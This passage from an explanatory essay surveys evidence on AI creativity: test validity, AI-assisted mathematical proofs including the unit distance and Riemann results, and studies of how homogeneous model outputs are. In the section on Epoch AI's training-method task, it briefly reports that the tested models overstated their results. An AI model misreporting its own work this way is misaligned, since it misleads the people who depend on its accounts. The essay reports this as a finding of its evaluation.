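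Distance in meaning measures only novelty, and the DAT gives no credit for connecting the words in a list such as "rosemary, prickle, senate". Psychologists accept this shortcut because people who are good at making such lists also tend to have some other creative skills. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a model trained on most of the web. The scores for stories have been checked against human ratings of human writing, but Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues warn that the scores may not be valid for text by models. An earlier study they cite judged stories against a set of creative-writing criteria, and models' stories met the criteria three to ten times less often than professionals' stories did.

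### Practice, retries and length

Models may also have seen the tests in training. The DAT's instructions are online, and researchers have used the AUT for decades, so discussions of it and sample answers are easy to find. Outsiders can't check most companies' training data. Haase and colleagues found that naming the test in the prompt raised Claude 3.5's average on the DAT from the 49th to the 78th percentile. The model may have recognised the test, or the name may have made the task clearer. Zhuo and colleagues asked for summaries of 250 real films, and the models could have remembered some of them. CREATE's questions are new, but they draw on facts from Wikidata, a public database, because the test is about connecting known facts.

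Most of these studies score only first answers, although Wadhwa and colleagues also pooled repeated attempts at CREATE's questions, and pooling gave the highest scores. A person can ask a model many times, keep the best reply and edit it, so a model's average may understate what a careful user gets. The human writers in the fiction study had unlimited time to revise, while each fine-tuned model wrote one passage. Scoring answers one at a time can also overstate a model's originality, since its DAT score would stay high even if it gave every user the same list.

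Length matters most for fiction. Chakrabarty and colleagues wrote that the models they tested could not keep a story coherent and well plotted over thousands of words without help, though they expected this to change. They argue that a short excerpt isolates the voice and quality a writer must sustain in a longer work, and that people already assemble whole books from AI-written pieces. They estimated that raw text for a novel would cost about $81 per author, against $25,000 for a trained writer, but this leaves out the labour of steering and editing the pieces. A 450-word excerpt also has little room for a plot to develop or characters to change. Writers who use these tools complain most about stock plots and predictable endings, but the experiment did not test how well models invent plots, because the researchers supplied the events of every passage.

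## Have models produced ideas that were new to everyone?

It is easier to judge whether an idea is new to everyone in mathematics than in lists of nouns or story excerpts. Nobody knows every story, but mathematicians publish what they prove, experts on a famous problem know what others have tried, and a person or a computer can check a proof step by step. Since May 2026, AI models have settled several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

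### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a line gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. Two grid points that differ by 1 step across and 8 steps up are √65 apart, because 1² + 8² = 65. Points that differ by 4 and 7 steps are also √65 apart. Counting every direction, each point away from the edge has 16 neighbours at this distance, so shrinking the grid until √65 becomes one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. With 1,105 in place of 65, each point has 32 such neighbours, and there are about 16*n* pairs.

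Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in even more ways, but they need larger grids. Erdős's construction gives

pairs ≈ *n*^(1 + C ÷ log log *n*)

where C is a constant. Since log log *n* grows without limit, though extremely slowly, the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In precise terms, for any fixed number δ above zero, a large enough set of points would always have fewer than *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Mathematicians had proved only a much higher limit, a constant multiple of *n*^(4/3), in 1984.

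In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model, which it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems, had disproved the conjecture. The model proved that, for some fixed δ and infinitely many values of *n*, there are arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs. Its proof gave no value for δ, but the Princeton mathematician Will Sawin showed that 0.014 works. For a million points, that bound is only about 1.2 pairs per point, while the grid based on 1,105 gives about 15. The new bound exceeds the old grid's count only when *n* is enormous, but the conjecture was about what happens as *n* grows without limit.

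Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, gives a simplified version a few pages long, followed by comments from each of the nine.

The proof starts by treating each grid point as a Gaussian integer, a number *a* + *bi* in which *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. Gaussian integers belong to a number field, a system made by adding numbers such as *i* or √2 to the ordinary fractions. A field's degree is how many fractions it takes to specify one of its numbers. The field with *i* has degree 2, because each number needs an *a* and a *b*. The model replaced this field with others of higher and higher degree.

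We can plot the numbers of a larger field in more than one way. In a field that contains both *i* and √2, for example, we can read √2 as 1.414… or −1.414…, since both square to 2, and the two readings can put the same number at different points in the plane. The model's construction collects numbers that lie within a fixed distance of zero in every reading, then plots them using only one. Two of the plotted points are one unit apart if the difference between their numbers has length 1 in that reading.

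Numbers of length 1 can be built from primes that split into factors. In the Gaussian integers, 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*), and dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length 1 because 3² + 4² = 5². In a field of higher degree, the same prime can split into more factors, which gives many more ways to combine them.

Suppose each step up in degree multiplies the number of points by 100 and the number of unit pairs by 110. The number of pairs is then the number of points to the power of about 1.02 (log 110 ÷ log 100), and this exponent stays the same as the sets grow. To make the pairs grow faster than the points, the proof needs an endless sequence of fields whose numbers do not become too thinly spread. Golod and Shafarevich showed in 1964 how to build such sequences.

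### Why had nobody found it?

Much of the proof was already in the literature. Alon and colleagues credit its crucial ideas, at least in retrospect, to earlier number theorists. The new step was using fields of ever higher degree to place points in a plane.

Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks mathematicians missed this because one person had to meet four unlikely conditions. They had to spend a lot of time on the problem and try seriously to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős had always believed it. They also had to think that extending the grid to other number fields was worth a long exploration, and know enough class field theory, a specialised part of number theory, to see that existing results supplied the fields they needed. The model met all four, which Bloom attributes to its great patience and familiarity with a vast range of techniques.

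Sawin explains why the third condition was a barrier. The natural way to extend the grid is to pick one field and take larger and larger regions of it. Every choice of field gives exactly Erdős's old count, so nothing suggests that a sequence of fields would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of using fields of increasing degree, but he found the idea "very scary" and says such attempts often take up a lot of time and then fail. According to Arul Shankar, the model spent most of its written reasoning trying to build a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

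Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the nine mathematicians, or others like them, would have found the counterexample a month earlier if they had spent as long looking for it as they later spent studying the answer. But they had no particular reason to look. Even if she is right that people could have found it, the result was still new to everyone.

### How many hints would an expert need?

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved the next morning to learn that the model had disproved it. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, but he thought a proof would have needed a major new idea.

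To make this distinction more exact, Gowers proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. He and colleagues at Cambridge suggest a score of roughly

difficulty = 2ᵏ + *t*

where *k* is the length of the hints in bits (zeros and ones), and *t* is the time the expert then needs. An expert with no hints could try every possible string of *k* bits, of which there are 2ᵏ. Ten bits of hints save a search through about a thousand possibilities, and thirty bits save one through about a billion.

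Gowers suggests that the hints for the unit distance problem might include looking for a counterexample and generalising the best known construction. Sawin proposed another, to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes to a bounded size, and thought it would have helped a lot without making the rest routine. The hints are short because most of them would apply to many other problems.

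Gowers would count the advice to look for a counterexample rather than a proof as more than one bit of information, because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. An expert who gave it a 1 in 32 chance of being false would learn five bits from the hint. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture.

Gowers guessed that this proof needs few hints in total. He suspected that the proof by Larry Guth and Nets Katz of a related Erdős conjecture, on the number of different distances among *n* points, would have needed many more, because it used several surprising ideas. AI might therefore have an advantage on problems that take wide knowledge and a willingness to try unlikely things. Gowers called this speculation and did not expect any such limit to last. He bet that models would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss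 as easier than they had looked.

No one has calculated a score for either proof, and it would depend on which expert received the hints. Hindsight also makes hints look shorter than they are. Tsimerman points out that this proof involved many choices that could have gone wrong, although it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

### The Riemann hypothesis

By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped to settle another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, with a counterexample. A polynomial map uses polynomial formulas to send each point of a space to another point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map must undo the first if the first map's Jacobian determinant, which describes how it stretches space, is the same non-zero number everywhere. The counterexample shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture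 counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample takes very little time to check and that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it.

The Riemann hypothesis was a different kind of problem because it turned out to be true, so no single example could settle it. It concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula predicts this number with an error of about 38,000. Roughly, the hypothesis is that the error for numbers up to *x* never gets much larger than √*x*, which is a million when *x* is a trillion. The generalised version is a similar claim about primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

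Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of both versions of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, arguing that people could once ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign, and a week before the release forecasters had expected a proof around 2035.

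Alpöge says he supplied the direction. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for polynomials instead of whole numbers, and one of the proofs, by Sergei Stepanov, uses multiplicity. A polynomial of degree 100 can be zero at no more than 100 points. If it is zero with multiplicity 10 at each point, meaning that its first nine derivatives are also zero there, there can be at most 10 points. Higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit. An equivalent for whole numbers is hard to find because whole numbers can't be differentiated.

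Ideas from a simplified problem suggested a substitute, a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift turns one highly symmetrical function into another with a different set of symmetries, and each link imitates one more order of multiplicity. Alpöge says he guided the work to the right setting, and then Claude "far outpaced" him. Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* links when the sum over primes runs up to *X*, an idea Alpöge says is enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

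Baiying Liu's written version of the proof makes it possible to see why that length works. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, estimates the size of one determinant, a single number that summarises a large table of numbers, from above and from below. Comparing the estimates gives, in simplified form,

(error in a weighted count of primes) × *m* ≤ a slowly growing factor

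where *m* is the number of links. With a fixed number of links, this would say almost nothing. With about √*x* links, the error is at most about 1/√*x*, which for this weighted count is the accuracy that the Riemann hypothesis requires. Liu rounds √*x* up to a power of two, so for *x* = 1,000,000 the chain has 1,024 links. In both this proof and the unit distance proof, a quantity that one might have kept fixed grows with the problem.

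The later parts rely on the theory of these symmetrical functions for larger groups of symmetries. Alpöge also says he has little command of that theory, so Claude had to handle much of the technical work there. This is his own account, and he works for the company that makes Claude. The work also built on an earlier AI result, a determinant version of Stepanov's argument that OpenAI announced on 6 October. Alpöge's timeline runs from that announcement to 16 November.

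### How much of the proof do people understand?

Alpöge released the proof only as code, about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. They had used two separate tools to confirm that the code proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and had run the proof through several independently written checkers. Michael Rubinstein's tests at the University of Waterloo gave the same result. Rubinstein writes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

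None of these checks showed how the proof works. On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put this one last. He wrote that, at first sight, it seemed to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a vast set of links between number theory and symmetry. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said four days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

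Alpöge had joked that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted Lean code for the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The shorter code passed the same kinds of checks.

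Explanations for human readers took longer. Rubinstein produced a 265-page guide within two days, with the help of three AI systems, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Liu's paper followed at the end of the month. It runs to more than 550 pages and relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. On 29 November Liu and a group called AxiomMath each released an extension of the result to certain larger number fields. The two methods differ substantially, so at least some mathematicians could already adapt the main idea.

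In early December, the written proof still needed someone who understood it from start to finish, which was especially important because Liu had used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for drafting, reasoning and checking. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis but is withholding the money for now, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026). The institute's rules require mathematicians to understand the proof and broadly accept it, so a computer check alone is not enough.

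### Does a proof have to give understanding?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede would go further than the Clay Institute. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that a proof should be something people can share, understand and gain insight from. For most of history, anyone who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. Other mathematicians could then follow the argument and, in principle, check it themselves. A computer can check a proof written as code without anyone grasping the ideas. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are widely seen as the ideal because they make every step explicit, but they think the flood of AI-generated ones should make mathematicians reconsider what they want from a proof.

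Thomas Hales, whose proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres was later checked by computer, says in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that he cares instead about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science. On this view, a correct proof is worth having even before anyone has digested it. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out that hundreds of theorems assume the hypothesis. All of them are now true without that assumption.

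Others agree that understanding is the goal but treat it as a separate job. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) describes a widespread feeling that proofs have always stood in for human understanding, and that they lose this role when a machine can generate them without that understanding. Sanderson proposes giving good explanations the kind of academic credit that new proofs have had. In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao asked mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it.

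I think the reply is right about novelty. The number of people who can follow a proof doesn't affect whether the theorem is true or whether anyone had proved it before. A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Within about eight hours, according to Torres, several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

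De Toffoli and Duede make a stronger case about explanations. A computer check covers only the code, so a written account published alongside it can still be wrong. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof behind OpenAI's announced result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written proof. Until specialists have worked through a long argument, nobody can say with confidence which of its ideas are new and which come from earlier work.

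Their objection hardly applies to the unit distance proof. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who commented on it, quickly convinced himself that it was correct, and Shankar called it a very "human" proof. Victor Wang says the final version takes only a few pages and assumes about a semester or two of graduate number theory. Even so, Bloom gives only a "moderated yes" on whether the proof has improved our understanding of discrete geometry. It shows that number theory has more to contribute there than people suspected, but it brings no powerful new geometric tools, which he thinks proving the conjecture would probably have required.

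### Inventing a training method

Outside mathematics, the evidence is less favourable to the models. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run experiments, and spent thousands of dollars on them. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the improvement that the human method gives, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method. They already knew of it, so their results are weak evidence about invention.

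One likely reason for the difference is feedback. A model working on a proof can reject a bad step by reasoning alone, and a computer can check a finished formal proof. A model testing a training method has to run an experiment each time, and the result shows how well the method did but not what to try next. Search and reward can turn up new solutions, but both work much better when solutions are easy to check.

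The two kinds of evidence also differ in how people choose the cases. Litt points out that the best independent mathematics by AI has come from running models through whole lists of problems, of which they solve some. The public hears about the successes, and Wood warns that the unit distance result does not show how often models have claimed proofs that were wrong. Epoch AI instead fixed the task in advance and reported the failures. Its standard was high because it compared the models with a human method already known to work. Most human researchers trying to improve AI training with a few thousand dollars would not have matched that method either. The mathematical results therefore better show what models can do at their best, while Epoch AI's test better shows what to expect from a model given one particular open problem.

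### Which kind of creativity?

The unit distance proof fits Boden's combinational creativity best, since it joined number theory to a question about points in a plane. It is also partly exploratory, because the model extended Erdős's construction to other number fields. The model dropped a belief about the answer that nearly every expert held, whereas Kekulé dropped a rule about what a molecule could be. The Jacobian counterexample looks exploratory, because mathematicians had already defined exactly what would count as one and the difficulty was finding it. A successful new training method could have been either kind, but the models that had not seen the human method made little progress towards one.

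The Riemann proof is harder to classify. Joining Stepanov's argument and theta lifts, which both already existed, is combinational, though on a far larger scale than in the unit distance proof. A chain of lifts that grows with the problem might be more than a combination if it gives mathematicians a new way to work with whole numbers. The extensions of 29 November are an early sign that it could, but they cover closely related statements. People judge Kekulé's ring transformational partly because of the chemistry that followed, and by early December the Riemann proof had been available to mathematicians for only about two weeks.

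## How alike are the outputs of one model, and of different models?

A model that can prove a new theorem may still give most of its users the same slogan. Requests for a slogan, a plot or a metaphor have many good answers, so a model could in principle give a different one each time. To find out whether it does, researchers ask one model the same question many times and compare the answers. They also ask models from different companies, to see whether someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude or Gemini will get different ideas.

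### The Artificial Hivemind

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected 26,070 open-ended questions from people's chats with GPT-4. About 58 per cent asked for creative content and 15 per cent for ideas, with some overlap.

The researchers put 100 of these questions to 25 models, 50 times each. For each model and question, they turned the 50 answers into embeddings and averaged the cosine similarity of all 1,225 pairs. The average was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The models ran at a temperature of 1, with a setting that excluded the least likely words, which together made up about a tenth of the total probability. The researchers also tried min-p, a method its inventors promoted as a way to get more variety, at a temperature of 2. Even then, 61 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8.

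Answers from different models were often about as close. The average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of slim phone cases with bold designs, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." In *IDEAFix*, the ideas suggested by models from different companies also leaned heavily towards digital technology.

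Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to a question and picked out the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one.

The paper's main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers plotted the 1,250 answers, with similar answers close together, and described two clusters. The larger one compared time to a river and the smaller one to a weaver. If that is right, someone who asks any of the 25 models for a metaphor about time will probably get one of these two ideas.

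### Rivers, thieves and weavers

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the answers form two clusters. The chart shows only the two directions in which the answers' embeddings differ most. Answers that overlap on it may be far apart in the full space, just as two people on different floors of a building can share a spot on its ground plan. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 mostly newer models for metaphors about time and 11 other topics. The two directions such a chart shows accounted for only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. They then used three methods to group the answers by their full embeddings. The methods gave different numbers of groups, from 4 to 52 per topic, but always more than two.

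They also ran a simpler test that needed no embeddings. Claude Fable 5 read each answer about time and recorded what it compared time to. Schaeffer's team did this for 750 new answers and for 2,150 answers from 43 models that Jiang and colleagues had shared with them:

| What the answer compared time to | New answers | Answers from the original study |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| A thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
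| A weaver or weaving | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The shares for the new answers add up to more than 100 per cent because some answers offered several metaphors. The new answers also included sculptors (18.4 per cent), glaciers, candles, calligraphers and many rarer images. The river dominated, and the weaver was never nearly as common.

Many of the rarer images came from the 132 of the 750 new answers that listed several metaphors for the user to choose from. Five models wrote most of these lists. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, 85 per cent used the river. The effective number of images was 6.2 across all the answers but only 1.9 among these, slightly below the 2.0 that two equal clusters would give. Jiang and colleagues were therefore wrong to describe the answers as two clusters, but people who ask for one metaphor about time are even more likely to get the same one than two clusters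 would suggest.

Schaeffer and colleagues chose 12 topics before collecting any data, and each model's answers about time were more alike than its answers about any other topic. When they pooled the models' answers, time ranked third for similarity. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes "two visually prominent regions" on the chart, which is not a count of the models' ideas.

### What does a similarity of 0.8 mean?

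The cut-off of 0.8 is also hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues offered one reference point, the similarity of answers to different questions, which is usually between 0.1 and 0.2. But two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a length and tone, so they would score much higher than that even if their ideas had nothing in common. Jiang and colleagues state in the revised paper that their reference point is not a matched baseline.

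Schaeffer and colleagues instead measured how similar two answers are when they respond to the same question with different ideas, such as a river and a thief. When they had Claude Fable 5 label the ideas in answers to 15 questions, the typical similarity was 0.70. When they identified ideas by grouping the embeddings of answers to 50 questions, it was 0.72.

Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all same-question pairs in the original study. The answers were therefore more alike than a shared question alone would make them, but a score above 0.8 does not show that two answers contain the same idea.

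The finding that the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models has the same problem. If the 25 models were impossible to tell apart, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of them, whereas completely distinct models would give a result of one. Eight is closer to one, but nobody knows what number 25 varied human writers would produce.

The new data were in line with one of Jiang and colleagues' main results. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was 0.805. The 15 models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the effect was still present in newer models. The critics dispute what Jiang and colleagues concluded from the score. They also reject the conclusion that only changes in training can fix the problem, because rewording the prompt made answers more varied on most of the critics' measures.

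Neither team compared the models with people. Many people might also describe time as a river, an image that goes back to the Greek philosopher Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some answers to three prompts from online workers, but dropped them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Their baseline consists of models' answers, so any style that the models share when writing about the same topic could raise it and make the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

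### Do people's answers vary more?

Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2026) compared models with people in *Large language models are homogeneously creative*. They had 102 people recruited through Prolific and 22 language models take the Alternate Uses Task, the Divergent Association Task and Forward Flow. In Forward Flow, participants get a starting word such as "candle" and give the next word that comes to mind, then the word that follows from that one, for up to 20 words.

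Measured one at a time, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The models did slightly better on the first two tests and slightly worse on Forward Flow. The researchers then embedded each person's or model's whole response and measured its distance from everyone else's in the same group. To avoid comparing close relatives, they used only seven models, each from a different company. An early version of the paper, *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), gives these averages:

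| Average distance between two responses | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Alternate Uses Task | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Forward Flow | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Divergent Association Task | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Alternate Uses Task, one-word uses only | 0.71 | 0.85 |

People's answers varied more than the models' on every test. Both groups answered the same questions, so a shared topic can't explain the gap. A shared style might explain some of it, since the models could phrase their uses for a brick or a book in the same way. The last row of the table includes only single-word uses, which leave little room for style. There the gap halves, from 0.28 to 0.14, so the style of longer answers may account for part of the gap but not all of it.

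Online workers may also have used chatbots, which would make people's answers look more alike and hide some of the gap. Wenger and Kenett removed 12 suspicious participants and compared the rest with people who took the tests in person in earlier studies. The in-person group was somewhat more varied on the Alternate Uses Task and somewhat less varied on the other two tests.

Switching to a different company's model made little difference. Five of Meta's Llama models had an average distance of 0.441 from one another, compared with 0.445 for models from different companies. Wenger had expected some sameness but told PsyPost that she "was surprised by the degree" (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models*).

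### How much does each new essay add?

In *Homogenizing effect of large language models (LLMs) on creative diversity*, Moon, Green and Kushlev asked how the difference changes as a collection grows. They analysed 2,200 college admissions essays by people and GPT-4, using a measure they call the diversity growth rate, which is the amount of new material each extra essay adds to the collection.

Suppose the first human essay in a pile contains four ideas, and the second and third each add three new ones, for a total of ten. In a pile of GPT-4 essays, the first also contains four ideas, but the second adds only one and the third adds none, for a total of five. After the first essay, the human pile gains an average of three ideas per essay and the GPT-4 pile gains half an idea. An admissions officer who read only the first essay in each pile would see no difference in the number of ideas, but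 the gap would widen with every additional essay.

Moon and colleagues found that each additional human essay contributed more than each additional GPT-4 essay, and that the difference grew as they added essays. The difference persisted when they changed GPT-4's prompt and settings.

An early analysis, *Human-Generated Content Achieves More Divergence than LLM-Generated Content* (Moon, Kronthal and colleagues, 2024), scored pools of up to 34 essays on how widely they range in meaning, rather than counting their ideas. Single essays scored almost the same, averaging 829.9 for people and 826.9 for GPT-4. Each doubling of the pool added about 0.41 points to the human score but only about 0.03 to GPT-4's. Both gains are small, since single human essays typically differ from the average by about 8 points. The study is therefore better at showing whose score grows faster as essays are added than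 at showing how much variety a reader would notice.

The human figure also depends on whose essays the researchers use. Each doubling added about 0.53 points when they drew nearly equal numbers of applicants from six racial and ethnic groups, compared with 0.41 when they sampled applicants at random.

Admissions essays are a hard test for a model because applicants write about their own different lives, and GPT-4 has no life to write about. An applicant who gave GPT-4 a page of personal notes would probably get a more distinctive essay than one who only asked for an essay. The result applies best to text that a model writes with little information about the user. It takes experiments on people who write with AI help to show what happens in the more common case, where the person and the model both contribute.

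### Counting identical words

Most of this evidence relies on embeddings, whose scores are hard to interpret. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) instead counts identical answers. Parikh gave 105 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a set of 96 prompts, most of them like "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Most of the models answered each prompt eight times.

"Oak" made up 95 per cent of the answers about trees, "hammer" 95 per cent of those about tools and "rose" 92 per cent of those about flowers. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. The most varied category was virtues, where the top answer, "honesty", made up 23 per cent. One prompt asked for a word without setting a category. The models answered "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time and gave only 122 different words in 816 answers.

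Models that avoided the top answer usually agreed on the next one. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard, and of the inventors other than Edison, 95 per cent were Tesla. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit, and 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent were rambutan.

The pattern held when Parikh removed the one-word limit and took the first answer in each longer reply, and oak still made up 95 per cent of answers. The limit did affect which people the models named. Picasso was the most common painter in one-word answers, but Vincent van Gogh led when the models could write more.

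Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates who had listed members of everyday categories in surveys around 2004, counting the first item on each student's list as that student's answer. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that could be compared. On average, the most common answer made up 69 per cent of the models' answers and 36 per cent of the students'. Only 31 per cent of students said oak when asked for a tree. Fourteen per cent said orange when asked for a fruit, but the models said it in only 3 of 828 answers.

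The models' answers were still less varied than the students' when each model, like each student, had only one vote. In the 14 categories where this comparison was possible, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Even so, 92 per cent of the models' votes went to answers that at least one student had also given.

Countries were the clearest exception. Two thirds of the students named the United States, their own country, while the models named it twice in 820 answers and spread the rest across Japan, France, Canada and others. People's answers depend on where they live, so a sample of students from many nations would have been far more varied. The comparison is also imperfect because the students were writing long lists and the models were giving one answer. In addition, few people who ask for an example of a tree need it to be original.

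### Different from other models, or different each time?

Parikh also scored how unusual each model's answers were among the other models':

score = average of −log₂(share of the other models' answers that match)

An answer scores 1 if it makes up half of the other models' answers, and 3 if it makes up an eighth. A small correction keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30. All the other models averaged below 3.7.

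A model can get a high score in two ways, which affect users differently. Claude Fable 5 answered "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight attempts, so its users would get something different from users of most other models, but the same as one another. Other models score high because their answers vary from one attempt to the next. WizardLM-2, which Parikh classes with the models tuned to have a persona, scored 3.04 at the usual temperature but 0.94 at a temperature of 0, where the program always takes the most probable word. Its most probable answers were therefore ordinary, and it scored higher at the usual temperature because it gave other answers more often.

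The census suggests that asking several models, or one model several times, adds little variety for short, familiar requests, because most models have the same most common answer and repeat it.

### Are newer models more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, looked for a trend across 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. The models listed uses for ten everyday objects and answered the 100 questions from the Hivemind study. The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date and, within each group, measured the distance between answers to the same prompt from different companies' models.

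To stop companies with many models from dominating the results, Patel and colleagues picked one model per company at random in each group, fitted a straight line through the nine groups and repeated this 1,000 times. Every line sloped downwards for both sets of prompts. The average distance fell much more for unusual uses, from about 0.50 to below 0.40, than for the everyday questions, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

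The fall for everyday questions is small enough that changes in the length or layout of answers might explain it, and the researchers did not control for either. Each model also answered each prompt only once, and the earliest groups contain few models. The fall for unusual uses is harder to dismiss, but it is smaller than the gap between how much models vary and how much people do. Wenger and Kenett, who used the same embedding model and a similar task, measured an average distance of 0.74 between people, and even the 2023 models were much closer to each other than that.

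In Parikh's test of one-word answers, GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models tended to become more conventional with later releases. GPT scores, for example, fell from 2.06 for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Claude scores fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Opus 4.5, then rose again to 1.76 for Fable 5 and 1.98 for Sonnet 5.5, but only to 1.35 for Opus 5.5. When Parikh compared models of similar size, there was no clear trend across the six main families. Parikh also tested 41 models in July 2026 and again in September and October, and their answers changed no more than chance would produce.

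There is reasonable evidence that models have grown more alike at listing unusual uses for objects, but only weak evidence that they have done so on open-ended requests in general.

### Pictures redrawn from captions

Dolan reports that Wenger and Kenett warned that their results might not carry over to drawing or composing music. An experiment with pictures found that they drifted strongly towards stock images, though it tested a pair of models working together. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Arend Hintze, Frida Proschinger Åström and Jory Schossau (2025) had the image generator Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a text prompt. LLaVA, a model that can describe images, then wrote a caption for it. Stable Diffusion XL drew a new picture from the caption alone, and so on for 100 rounds.

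Hintze and colleagues ran 700 of these loops from varied starting prompts. The pictures drifted from their original subjects and settled on about a dozen motifs, including lighthouses in storms, grand interiors and cities at night. The researchers compared the results to elevator music. Changing the temperature did not prevent this convergence.

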